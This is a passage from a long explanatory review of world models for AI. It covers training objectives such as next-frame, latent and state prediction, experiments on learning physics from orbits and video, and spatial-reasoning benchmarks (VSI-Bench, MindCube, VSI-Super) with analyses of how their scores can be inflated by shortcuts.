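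A point cloud of static objects doesn't help with a cup that someone has moved. *Spatial Memory Intelligence*, from October 2026, may offer a more flexible option. Its system uses an image and video understanding model to manage what a long-video generator keeps in memory, partly to stop errors from entering the memory and spreading.

### The bitter lesson

The Bitter Lesson, which World Labs invoked for RTFM, comes from a 2019 essay of that name by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. The lesson is bitter because built-in human knowledge usually helps at first, but general methods later overtake it. Sutton's examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had spent years designing detectors for edges and shapes before networks learned better ones from data.

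LVSM's lead over GS-LRM and the failure of splats in RayZer both fit this pattern. World Labs draws the same conclusion. It calls meshes and splats the "trusted workhorse" of computer graphics but says that they "do not trivially scale to more data and compute". This is consistent with selling Marble, because offering meshes or splats as an output format doesn't require building them into the network. A game studio needs a mesh because its physics engine reads meshes, however the model produced it. Atlas can likewise output splats without using them as its internal representation.

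The camera poses in RTFM and Atlas are harder to reconcile with Sutton's argument, since even a weak prior is built-in knowledge. But his argument is about the long run, and a company that has to run its model on one graphics chip this year can reasonably use such a prior.

Han, a researcher at Meta, goes further and argues that explicit geometry can become a bottleneck, and that spatial structure should emerge from joint training on text, images and video with a modest amount of 3D data. That is a prediction about future models. For now, the ablations in RayZer and *Depth Anything 3* suggest that describing cameras as rays makes learning much easier.

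### A saving that may last

None of these experiments found a spatial skill that a general network could not learn from enough data, so built-in geometry seems to save data and computing power but not to be permanently necessary. Those savings may persist as networks grow. PRoPE's lead shrank with a hundred times more computing, but the advantage of built-in geometry stayed at about twofold in the experiments on falling objects and grew in those on atoms.

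One likely reason for the difference between splats and rays is that rays match reality more closely. Splats only approximate a scene and handle mirrors and thin wires badly, so a large network can learn something better. The line from a camera through a pixel is very nearly exact for an ordinary lens, so more data can't improve on it much, and giving it to the network takes almost no effort. A laboratory with a few thousand scenes has good reason to build in more geometry than this, while a company with millions of hours of video probably needs little beyond the camera rays, at least until someone wants to run the result in a physics engine.

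## What to train on: next words, next frames or next states

Camera rays give a network the geometry of its viewpoints, but what else it learns depends largely on what it has to predict during training. Language models train on next-token prediction, which works on any text and needs no labels. In the November 2025 essay, Li wrote that the field has long sought an equally simple task for world models, and that this is harder to achieve because the inputs and outputs are more complex. Li also wrote that the task must reflect the laws of geometry and physics, a condition next-token prediction never had to meet.

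Researchers have mostly tried predicting the next picture, predicting an internal summary of it, or predicting the state of the scene directly.

### Predicting the next frame

Next-frame prediction is the closest counterpart to next-token prediction. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argued that video could do for physical tasks what text had done for language, at a time when video generators were used mostly for entertainment. Like text, video is abundant and needs no labels, and it captures things that are hard to put into words.

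The obvious loss, the squared error of each pixel, works badly when the future is uncertain. Suppose a white ball sits on top of a ridge and is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left slope will be white (1) in half of the possible futures and black (0) in the other half. A guess of *g* costs on average

½(1 − g)² + ½g²

which is smallest at g = 0.5, so the network draws a grey ghost of the ball on each slope. Diffusion avoids this because it forms the picture in steps. Once the half-cleaned picture shows a ball on the left, the network has no reason to draw one on the right.

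The important part of a picture may be very small, and using diffusion doesn't change that. A ball 10 pixels wide covers about 79 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256-by-256 frame, or 0.12%. A model can draw the grass well, leave out the ball and still have a low loss.

Li's own candidate, next-view prediction, removes much of the uncertainty. In a still room, a few photographs and a camera pose nearly determine what the camera will see, so learning the room's geometry immediately lowers a network's loss. But views of a still room don't show how a cup falls, so next-view prediction meets only the geometric part of Li's condition. The physical part requires video of moving things.

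### Predicting a summary of the frame

Latent prediction trains a model to predict an internal summary of missing or future input instead of its pixels. The best-known example comes from Meta, where Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a network of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture.) They cut each clip into small blocks and hid some of them. An encoder turned the visible blocks into vectors, and a second network, the predictor, used those to guess the vectors of the hidden blocks. The loss is

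‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the whole clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks where the missing blocks were. The target comes from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights follow the original's slowly. The two bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences. Since the encoder chooses what goes into the vectors, it can leave out the flutter of individual leaves and keep the path of the ball.

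Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a small classifier on its output to test what the encoder had learned. On Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, V-JEPA 2 reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for InternVideo2, a video encoder trained largely with text, and 50.7% for DINOv2, an image encoder. On ImageNet, which tests recognition from single pictures, V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1%, below the 88.0% of an encoder trained on images with captions. The encoders had different training data, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the loss alone. Still, a lead on motion and a small deficit on appearance are what one would expect from a model trained to predict how things move.

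V-JEPA 2 also did well at predicting what a cook would do one second later. The right action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for an earlier system built on a language model with about eight times as many parameters. V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when predicting further ahead.

Latent prediction has a well-known failure called collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same vector. The predictor is then always right and the loss is zero, but the vectors are useless. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 relies on the slow copy and blocks training updates from reaching the target. This works, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that nobody fully understands why, since the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

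Their own model, which has LeCun as a co-author, uses a loss with two terms:

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared error in predicting the next frame's vector from the current one and an action. The second measures how far a batch of vectors departs from a bell curve along each of 1,024 random directions. If all the vectors were the same, they would form a single spike in every direction, and the penalty would be high. The closest earlier method needed seven terms and six adjustable settings, whereas this one has a single setting that matters, λ. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. Maes and colleagues could read physical quantities from its vectors, and its prediction error rose when they showed it physically implausible events. They tested it only in small simulated worlds, such as one where an arm pushes a block, so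 the results don't show how well the method would work on internet video.

A model can lose information without collapsing completely. V-JEPA 2's loss covers only the hidden blocks, so it doesn't directly reward precise vectors for the visible ones. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) extended the loss to all the blocks to get more detailed features. A model that learns its own targets can also lower its loss by favouring what stays the same in every frame, such as the kitchen wall. *MotionJEPA* (2026) addresses what it calls temporal feature collapse by making the vectors capture visual changes.

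### LeCun against both words and pixels

LeCun disagrees with both the language-model companies and Li, who builds models that generate pictures. He thinks that generating the signal, in words or in pixels, is the wrong way to learn about the world. In a September talk at the computer vision conference ECCV, he called pixel prediction a false problem, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). In July, he had described large language models as a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

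LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years and now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to pursue the idea, so he also has a commercial interest in it. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the goal of latent prediction but showed that current models are still brittle.

Tests of intuitive physics give similar results. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Quentin Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested the first V-JEPA on pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a clip in which an object vanishes while hidden behind a screen. The model was counted as correct if its prediction error was higher on the impossible clip. It scored 98% on a test called IntPhys, while a model trained to predict pixels and several multimodal language models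 scored close to chance. A few months later, some of the same researchers released IntPhys 2, which has more complex scenes. Most models, including those based on latent prediction, scored at or near chance (50%), while people were almost perfect.

The first result is good evidence that the choice of target matters. The second suggests that latent prediction had captured regularities of simple scenes but not yet a general sense of what objects can do.

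The contrast LeCun draws with video generators is also weaker than it sounds. Most video generators denoise a compressed version of the picture, so they too predict vectors. Unlike the vectors in LeCun's approach, theirs must let a decoder reconstruct the picture, including details such as leaves.

### Predicting the state

A simulator can record the position of each object instead of rendering a picture. The network then learns to predict the next state from the present one, as in the experiments on falling objects by Brehmer and colleagues. The loss is usually the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. A ball that fills 0.12% of the picture can be half of a two-object state, so the network can't reach a low loss without predicting the ball's position well.

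However, small errors accumulate when each prediction becomes input for the next. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated orbits, gave them 50 positions of a planet, and let them generate the next 50. The first predictions were nearly right, but the planet often ended up in the sun or flew off to infinity. The network had only seen perfect positions during training, and adding random noise to those positions taught it to recover from its own mistakes. A moderate amount of noise worked best, because too much obscured the signal.

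Obtaining the states is the harder problem, since few recordings of real scenes include physical measurements. A simulator can generate unlimited state data, but only for the physics its programmers put in, and a network trained on that data will also learn their simplifications.

### A model that predicts orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing Li's guess about orbits and Newton's law a few months before Li made it.

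They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens representing the planets' positions. They divided each coordinate's range, 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, into 7,000 bins about 2.1 million kilometres wide, and each bin became a token. The model predicted the next token, as a language model does. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen.

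Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet. Newton's law says that

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A model that had used this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples. With 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, its force predictions were poor. The researchers next trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

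The test is harsher than it looks because the positions given to the transformer reveal almost nothing about a planet's mass. A planet with twice the mass feels twice the force but follows the same orbit, so even a perfect understanding of gravity wouldn't let the transformer calculate the force exactly. But the force should still weaken with distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

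The same study found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on the moves of 20 million games nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The model had kept only as much of the board as it needed for the next move. An essay in The Gradient describes a cruder rule that other researchers found in an Othello model: if the move B4 does not come before A4 in the record, then B4 is empty. This is often true but doesn't follow from the rules of the game. The essay attributes such rules to the training objective, which rewards whatever predicts the next token. A collection of these rules may be easier to learn than a model of the board.

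### Ellipses or forces

Liu and colleagues traced part of the orbit model's failure to its tokens. Neighbouring bins start out with unrelated random vectors, so the network must learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The trained model had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit traced through its token vectors broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network can't work out a force that depends on distance unless it represents how far apart two points are.

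Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with plain coordinates and the token loss with squared error. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse than tokens, but once Liu and colleagues added the noise described above, it worked better at every amount of data they tested. This is one of the more useful results for weighing Li's claim, because it identifies a specific harm from treating space as words. It also shows that the fix can be simple, since the network remained a transformer that predicts a sequence.

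Even so, the improved network did not learn Newton's law. Given 100 past positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, much as Kepler would have done. The researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity with an R² of 0.998 (1 is perfect), but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When they limited the network to the last two positions, the R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

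The reason is visible in the formula for a small time step:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

If a planet's coordinate goes from 3 to 5, it will next go to 7 unless something pulls on the planet. If it goes to 6.6 instead, the pull accounts for the 0.4 difference. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the network has to compute the pull.

The result is a little less impressive than discovering Newton's law, because a network that correctly predicts the next position from the last two has already nearly computed the acceleration. The researchers chose two positions because they knew the law. They also used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues did, with a sun of fixed strength.

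The network that fitted ellipses predicted better over long stretches than the one that computed forces, because fitting a curve through many points averages out the noise. Training for accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore favor fitting ellipses. The force-computing network would do better only in cases the data didn't include, such as when a second star passes by and the orbit is no longer an ellipse.

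### Video models outside their training range

Bingyi Kang and colleagues had found the same weakness in video generators in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained diffusion models from scratch on up to 3 million simple animations of balls that rolled steadily, collided or flew in an arc. A simulator made the animations, so the researchers could compare the speed of each generated ball with the correct speed. For ball sizes and speeds within the training range, larger models and more data reduced the error to almost nothing. Outside that range, the error was at least ten times as large, and larger models and more data did little to reduce it.

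More variety in the training data helped the model handle new combinations of familiar things, whereas more data alone had not. In scenes assembled from eight kinds of object, human raters judged 67% of the videos physically abnormal when the model had trained on 6 types of scene, and 10% when it had trained on 60.

Kang and colleagues concluded from the models' mistakes that they copied the most similar case they had seen, matching colour first, then size, speed and shape. One model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes sent a slow ball that was rolling to the right back to the left, apparently because the nearest training example went that way. Another, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square.

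These were small models from 2024, trained only on cartoons. Training a generator on a large share of the world's video would cover a far wider range of situations, but the experiment doesn't show how much difference that would make.

### How physically realistic the large generators are

Saman Motamed and colleagues introduced the Physics-IQ test in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) and used it to test commercial video generators on real events. They filmed each of 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model is given the first three seconds, or a single frame, and generates the other five. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. Two takes of the same real event never match exactly, so the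 researchers count the level of agreement between them as 100%.

The best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0%, although its videos were the hardest of any model's to tell from real ones. Visual realism was evidently a separate skill from physical accuracy. The scoring is strict, since a video loses points if a domino falls plausibly but half a second late.

Scores roughly doubled within about a year. MAGI-1, a 2025 model from Sand AI that generates video chunk by chunk, scored 56.0% when given three seconds of video and 30.2% when given one frame. Much of that difference must come from the input, because a single frame of a rolling ball does not show its speed.

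In January 2026 Jianhao Yuan and colleagues reported a score of 62.6% in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*. They sampled many continuations from a video generator and used V-JEPA 2 to select and steer towards those that best matched its predictions. The generator could evidently produce more realistic physics than it usually did. The best score came from generating pixels and judging them by latent prediction, which counts against the view that one of the two objectives must replace the other.

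### Video models that solve puzzles

Google DeepMind has made the strongest case that video prediction can become general. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and treated the video it produced as the answer. "Zero-shot" means that nobody had trained the model for the task. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and 7 that they scored. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove noise from pictures, show how a tool works, and move a dot through a maze. The researchers compare the successive frames to the written steps a language model uses to reason.

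Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. Veo 3 also came close to a leading image editor at outlining objects. But it did worse than chance on puzzles that required it to reflect or rotate a shape, which is an important weakness in a model that is supposed to learn about space. Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to become general tools for vision, as language models did for text, and note that early language models also performed worse than specialised ones.

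Gu (2026), a co-author of that study, gives the theoretical argument in slides for a Stanford course: the best possible prediction comes from the shortest program that reproduces the data, so a system that predicts perfectly must have found the cause. Gu cites Veo 3 as evidence that predicting video and audio leads to physical understanding. The orbit experiments expose the argument's main weakness, because a transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly without finding Newton's law, which is a very short program. The theory applies to an ideal predictor, but training stops at the first rule that works well enough on the data.

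Later tests of Veo 3 and its rivals were less favourable. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) found Veo 3 good at short, local changes but unreliable on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. In 2026, *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* provided over a million training clips for 200 kinds of reasoning task. A video model trained on these clips showed early signs of solving kinds of task that were not in its training, though it still performed well below people.

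Some of the reasoning may come from a language model rather than from video, because commercial systems often use one to rewrite the user's request in more detail. Wiedemer and colleagues tested for this by giving several of the tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not solve them reliably from the picture. But *Thinking with Video* (Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that Sora 2 answered 92% of a set of mathematics problems by writing the solution in the video, and traced this skill mainly to the rewriting. When the researchers switched off the rewriting in a similar system, accuracy fell almost to zero. Success on mazes is therefore better evidence for video prediction than success on algebra.

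### Levine's explanation

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine (2025) offers a reason to expect this pattern. He begins with a hope many researchers shared, that next-token prediction resembles how the mind works. It is simple and produces abilities like those of the human mind, and in science a simple theory that explains a lot is usually right. If the resemblance holds, predicting video should work even better, because video is more plentiful than text and contains far more information about the physical world.

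When Levine wrote this in June 2025, video models had produced nothing comparable to the reasoning of language models. Levine attributes this to text recording human thought. Someone who writes out a proof or a recipe has already decided what matters and put the steps in order, and a model that predicts the text copies the results of that work. A video of a river contains a lot of physics but nobody's reasoning about it. Levine compares training on text to an indirect brain scan, and language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall, because the models learn from the text people put on the internet and have no direct access to the thinking behind it.

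This is a problem for Li's programme as well as for the language-model companies. If text prediction succeeded because of what text contains, an equally elegant task for video would not work as well. Levine concludes that machines will need to learn from their own experience, as people do.

Veo 3's maze results came out three months later and weaken Levine's factual premise more than his explanation. Many online videos show someone tracing the way through a maze or demonstrating a tool, and these record human thought just as text does. Veo 3 also trained on videos with written captions. To settle the question, someone would have to train a large model only on footage in which nobody solves anything, such as traffic, weather and animals, and then give it a maze. Nobody has published such an experiment. Levine's argument does fit the finding that video models do best when the task looks like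 something people film.

### Whether good continuation needs a model of the world

In a June 2026 reply to World Labs' taxonomy, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz argued that generative models contain no inner scene and don't need one. Objects in a generated video fall, collide and hide one another, although no physics engine is running. Physical laws left "fingerprints" on the training footage, and a model that continues the pattern reproduces their effects. If some of the predicted steps are actions, and their consequences become the next input, a model that only continues patterns begins to look like an agent. Barenholtz suspects that people may not need world models either.

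Part of this dispute is about words. A network that predicts what a camera will see is a world model in the broad sense, whether or not it represents the objects. The rest is empirical, and the evidence is mixed. LeWorldModel's vectors encode physical quantities, and the orbit networks encoded ellipses, so some networks build something like an inner model when it helps them predict. But the ellipse-fitting network supports Barenholtz, because it made the better forecasts without precisely representing the force.

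His argument is weakest on cases unlike the training data, because a model can learn only from effects that appear in that data. Kang and colleagues' slow ball rolled backwards because the training data contained no slow balls. A filmmaker can tolerate this, since most scenes resemble others and viewers will forgive an occasional odd bounce. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a new kind of gripper squeezes a new kind of cup has more reason to predict explicit states and to pay for the measurements this requires.

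## How to test a language-based model's grasp of space

Language-based models answer in words, so researchers usually test their grasp of space by showing them pictures or video and asking questions. Several such tests already existed when Li claimed in November 2025 that leading models rarely beat chance on distance, orientation and size. Li had helped create one of the best-known tests.

### VSI-Bench

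*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of just over 5,000 questions about 288 videos. Each video shows a real indoor space, such as a home, an office or a factory, filmed by someone walking through it. The videos come from three public 3D-reconstruction datasets, so each has a matching 3D scan with labelled boxes around the objects. People wrote the questions about routes, and a program generated the rest by filling in templates from these scans.

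Four of the eight question types ask for a number: how many chairs are in a room, how long an object's longest side is, how far apart two objects are, and how large the room is. The other four are multiple choice. They ask which of four objects is closest to a fifth, in which direction an object lies for someone standing at a second object and facing a third, which turns a robot should take to reach a goal, and in what order objects first appear.

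Multiple-choice questions are simply right or wrong. For numbers, the benchmark uses mean relative accuracy:

MRA = (1/10) Σ_θ 1[ |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ],  θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the true value, and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The answer faces ten tests, the easiest of which allows an error of just under 50% and the hardest just under 5%. The score is the share of tests it passes.

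One published question asks for the distance in metres between the kettle and the suitcase in an apartment. To find the true value, the program filled the box around each object with points and took the shortest distance between the two sets, which was 1.8 metres. A model receives the video (GPT-4o got 16 evenly spaced frames, Gemini the whole file), the question, and an instruction to reply with a single number. A reply of 1.5 would be off by 0.3 ÷ 1.8, or 16.7%, so it would pass the seven of the ten tests that allow errors of 20% or more and score 0.7. A reply of 2.8 would be off by 56% and score zero.

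People answered 400 of the questions, with unlimited time and replays, and averaged 79%. They scored between 94% and 100% on counting, order, direction, routes and relative distance. Few people can judge metres accurately by eye, and the overall average implies that participants scored only about 50% on the three measurement tasks.

### The first scores

The best of the 15 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged about 45%. GPT-4o scored 34%, and seven of the twelve open-source models did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Yang and colleagues also ran the models without the video. These are Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on the full benchmark:

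| Question type | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | 56.1 | 30.6 |
| Object size | 64.1 | 51.5 |
| Room size | 43.7 | 33.1 |
| Distance in metres | 31.0 | 11.5 |
| Which object is closest | 51.3 | 33.8 |
| Direction | 46.3 | 44.6 |
| Route | 36.0 | 33.5 |
| Order of appearance | 34.6 | 20.2 |

Li's later statement describes some of these results well. Watching the video improved Gemini's answers about direction by less than 2 points, and the models in general did little or no better than guessing on direction, routes and distances in metres. But the statement was wrong about size even then. Gemini's size estimates were not far from human accuracy, although a model can reach most of that accuracy without the video by using the typical lengths of objects such as sofas.

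### Written maps and written reasoning

Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step lowered its average by about 4%, and its size estimates got much worse. The same request raised its score on VideoMME, a general test of video understanding, from 77.2% to 79.8%.

Maps worked better. Yang and colleagues asked the model to place the objects in a room on a 10-by-10 grid, and counted the distance between two objects as correct if it was within one square of the true distance. The model got 64% of the closest pairs right, 28% of those about six squares apart, and none of the most distant. Its maps were fairly accurate within one part of a room but not across the whole room.

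When the model wrote a map first and then said which object was closest, its accuracy rose from 46% to 56%. Given the true map, it reached 66%, and with a finer true map, 78%. The test was probably small. The model also scored 46% on the 50 questions of this type in the subset that people answered, and if the test used only those 50, the ten-point gain was five more correct answers. A large open-source model improved from 36% to 42% with its own maps, but a smaller one fell from 40% to 32%.

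The model wrote the map as text, a list of object names with grid coordinates, so this result doesn't show that pictures work better than language. Coordinates helped while reasoning in sentences hurt, even though both are text, so the notation mattered more than the one-dimensional format. The harm from verbal reasoning may also have been a weakness of the models of the time. By August 2025, step-by-step prompts generally improved scores on OmniSpatial, another spatial benchmark.

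### GPT-5 compared with people

The fullest comparison from 2025 is by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, which first appeared as *Has GPT-5 Achieved Spatial Intelligence?* They ran leading models on eight benchmarks, including VSI-Bench. Guessing scores higher on a question with two options than on one with four, so they adjusted the multiple-choice scores:

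adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

On this scale, guessing scores 0% and a perfect score is 100%. GPT-5 averaged 43% and people averaged 86%. Under VSI-Bench's usual scoring, GPT-5 reached 55%, ten points above the best model of the previous December.

The averages combine very different results across skills. GPT-5 matched people at estimating sizes and at judging how objects are arranged within a single view. It scored below chance on mentally rotating 3D shapes, and when counting stacked blocks in a picture, it missed the hidden ones. The largest gaps, up to 80 points, came on questions that required a change of viewpoint. Li's statement, written three months after GPT-5's release, was therefore right about mental rotation but out of date about estimating size.

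### MindCube and the models of 2026

One of the eight benchmarks, MindCube, tests whether a model can piece a scene together from a few photographs. A typical problem gives one photograph of a room taken facing the window and another taken facing the door. The model must work out what would be to the left of someone standing by the sofa and facing the shelf, a view that neither photograph shows. Researchers mostly use a shorter version, MindCube-Tiny, which has 1,050 questions.

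In July 2026, *SpatialCLI* reported MindCube scores of 70.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In November, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on MindCube-Tiny in *S-Mind*. The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues. The adjusted column uses the formula above.

| | Tested | Accuracy | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 32.4 | 0 |
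| GPT-5 | 2025 | 56.3 | 35 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 63.6 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 83.9 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 84.2 | 77 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 2026 | 90.6 | 86 |
| People | | 94.6 | 92 |

In little more than a year, general-purpose models closed most of the gap on a test that had seemed to expose a basic weakness. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98.5% of the questions in which the camera turns on the spot and 78.3% of those in which it moves among objects.

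However, progress on one test of viewpoint doesn't guarantee progress on another. ViewSpatial tests whether a model can tell where things are from the camera's position or from that of a person in the scene. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.0%. Astra did slightly better from the person's viewpoint than from the camera's, so an inability to adopt another viewpoint can't be its only problem.

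### What still lags

Distances remain difficult. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) includes 500 questions about 20 filmed scenes. GPT-6 Astra got 98% right on height, 93% on relative position, 92% on depth and 72% on rotation, but only 50% on translation and 27% on distance. If the distance questions have four options, 27% is about what guessing would give, and Li's wording would still be accurate for that skill a year later. Astra scored 71.8% overall, slightly below the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%, although a difference of 12 questions in 500 could easily be luck.

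Models have improved a lot at navigation, another weakness on Li's list. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), where models have to find their way through a world made of blocks, GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%. Five of the eight models completed fewer than half. Astra's score falls to about 54% on a measure that also penalises detours, so it often arrives by a roundabout route.

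Planning a path from a single view is harder. GPT-6 Astra leads the models in *EgoPathBench* (2026). On a set of 50 questions, it scored 48.7, compared with 54.2 for people. It was slightly better than people at judging whether a spot was passable, but worse at connecting such spots into a route. On the larger set, it succeeded on 41.7% of routes when planning for a single point, but only 10.0% when planning for a body, even though the picture, target and waypoints were the same.

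Models are also still weak at combining views over a long video. *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (2026) found that current models often failed to recognise a place from a different angle, and matched flat images instead of keeping track of a layout.

Having to answer in words is probably not the main obstacle. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) let some models answer with a picture. The best of these, GPT Image 2, scored 54.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% answering in text and people scored 87.8%. The two models differ in other ways too, but the result doesn't suggest that models have spatial skills they can show only by drawing.

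### Questions that nobody needs to look at

More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", so a program that always answers 2 scores over 50% on them. It also gets partial credit of 0.4 for a room with three chairs, because its answer is off by 33%. LongVILA-8B, one of the models originally tested, scored higher on counting without the video (47%) than with it (29%), because it mostly answered 2 when it had no video.

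In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such regularities can raise a model's score. Several of them had also worked on VSI-Bench. They split the benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four of them with the correct answers, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. The model never saw a video, but its score rose from 24.7% to 42.7%, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with the videos.

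A model could learn that dishwashers hardly vary in size and that room sizes follow a predictable distribution. A robot could use this knowledge, but it also lets the model answer from the wording of the question alone, so its answers don't show whether it can understand the room in front of it.

The same problem affects models that are given the videos. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions about other rooms, built from the same templates. Its score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore possible without the video, though the first result alone would look like a big advance in spatial ability.

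They then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess and released the other 2,362 as VSI-Bench-Debiased. The trained model scored 48.7% on this version with video and 32.0% without. The difference between the two scores, which is what the video contributes, grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4.

The debiased version only partly fixes the problem. It dropped 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones, so its average measures a different mix of skills from the original's. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their text-only test on it, and they warn that removing questions can create new patterns.

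### The supersensing tests

*Cambrian-S* (2025), whose authors include both Li and LeCun, found that many popular video benchmarks mostly test language and object recognition. It proposed a more ambitious goal, "spatial supersensing", in which a model builds up a picture of the world from an endless stream of video. It also introduced a harder benchmark, VSI-Super, which has two parts. In the recall test, an object such as a teddy bear is inserted at four points in a video lasting between ten minutes and four hours, and the model must give the order in which it appeared in four places. In the counting test, which is essentially Li's own chair-counting example, the model must count the different objects of one kind, such as chairs, in a long video tour of many rooms.

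Within weeks, *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) showed that a very simple program could pass the recall test. The program uses an existing network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. It checks one frame a second, keeps the four that best match "teddy bear", and then checks which of them best match the bed, the bathtub and the other places. It has no map or language model and looks at each frame separately. It got 98.3% on ten-minute videos and about 95% on four-hour ones. The Cambrian-S model, which has a memory designed for the task, got 45% on the ten-minute videos.

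One check on the counting test plays each ten-minute video several times in a row, which leaves the correct answer, such as the number of different chairs, unchanged. The Cambrian-S model's score fell from 42.0% to 3.6% when the video played three times, and to zero with more repeats. Its counting method starts a new segment whenever the next frame is surprising, counts the objects in each segment, and adds up the results. This works if the camera never enters the same room twice, as was true of every video in the original test. When the video repeats, the model counts the same chairs again.

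The Cambrian-S team replied in an appendix to the critique. They called the experiments sound and accepted the counting failure as a known limitation. They had left out repeated rooms because including them made a general solution much harder to find, and said they probably needed to add them. But they defended the recall test by comparing it to hiding a random phrase in a long document to check a language model's memory, a test that a search command can also pass. They had also meant the model to watch the video before hearing the question, whereas the simple program knows from the start that it is looking for a teddy bear. They admitted that they hadn't made the intended order clear.

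The recall test is still a poor measure of spatial ability, though the point about timing is fair. A program could store a short numerical summary of every frame, 14,400 of them for a four-hour video, and search them once it received the question. It would follow the rule without representing the layout of the rooms. The counting test is closer to what Li has in mind, provided that the camera sometimes returns to a room.

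### How to read a score

The first step in interpreting a model's accuracy is to compare it with the chance level. An accuracy of 57% is weak if guessing gives 50%, but fairly good if guessing gives 25%. The number of questions matters too. On the ten-question tasks in *EgoPathBench*, a 20-point lead is a difference of two correct answers.

The next step is to check how the same model scores without the images or video. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% on VSI-Bench with the video and 32% without it, so the video added only 13 points. If the model was trained on similar questions, it should be compared with a text-only model that was also trained on them.

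A human score shows how much room models have to improve, but it needs careful interpretation because people are bad at some of the tasks. Matching people at estimating measurements in metres is a much smaller achievement than matching them at giving directions. Yang and colleagues also let people replay the videos freely, while many of the models saw only 32 frames.

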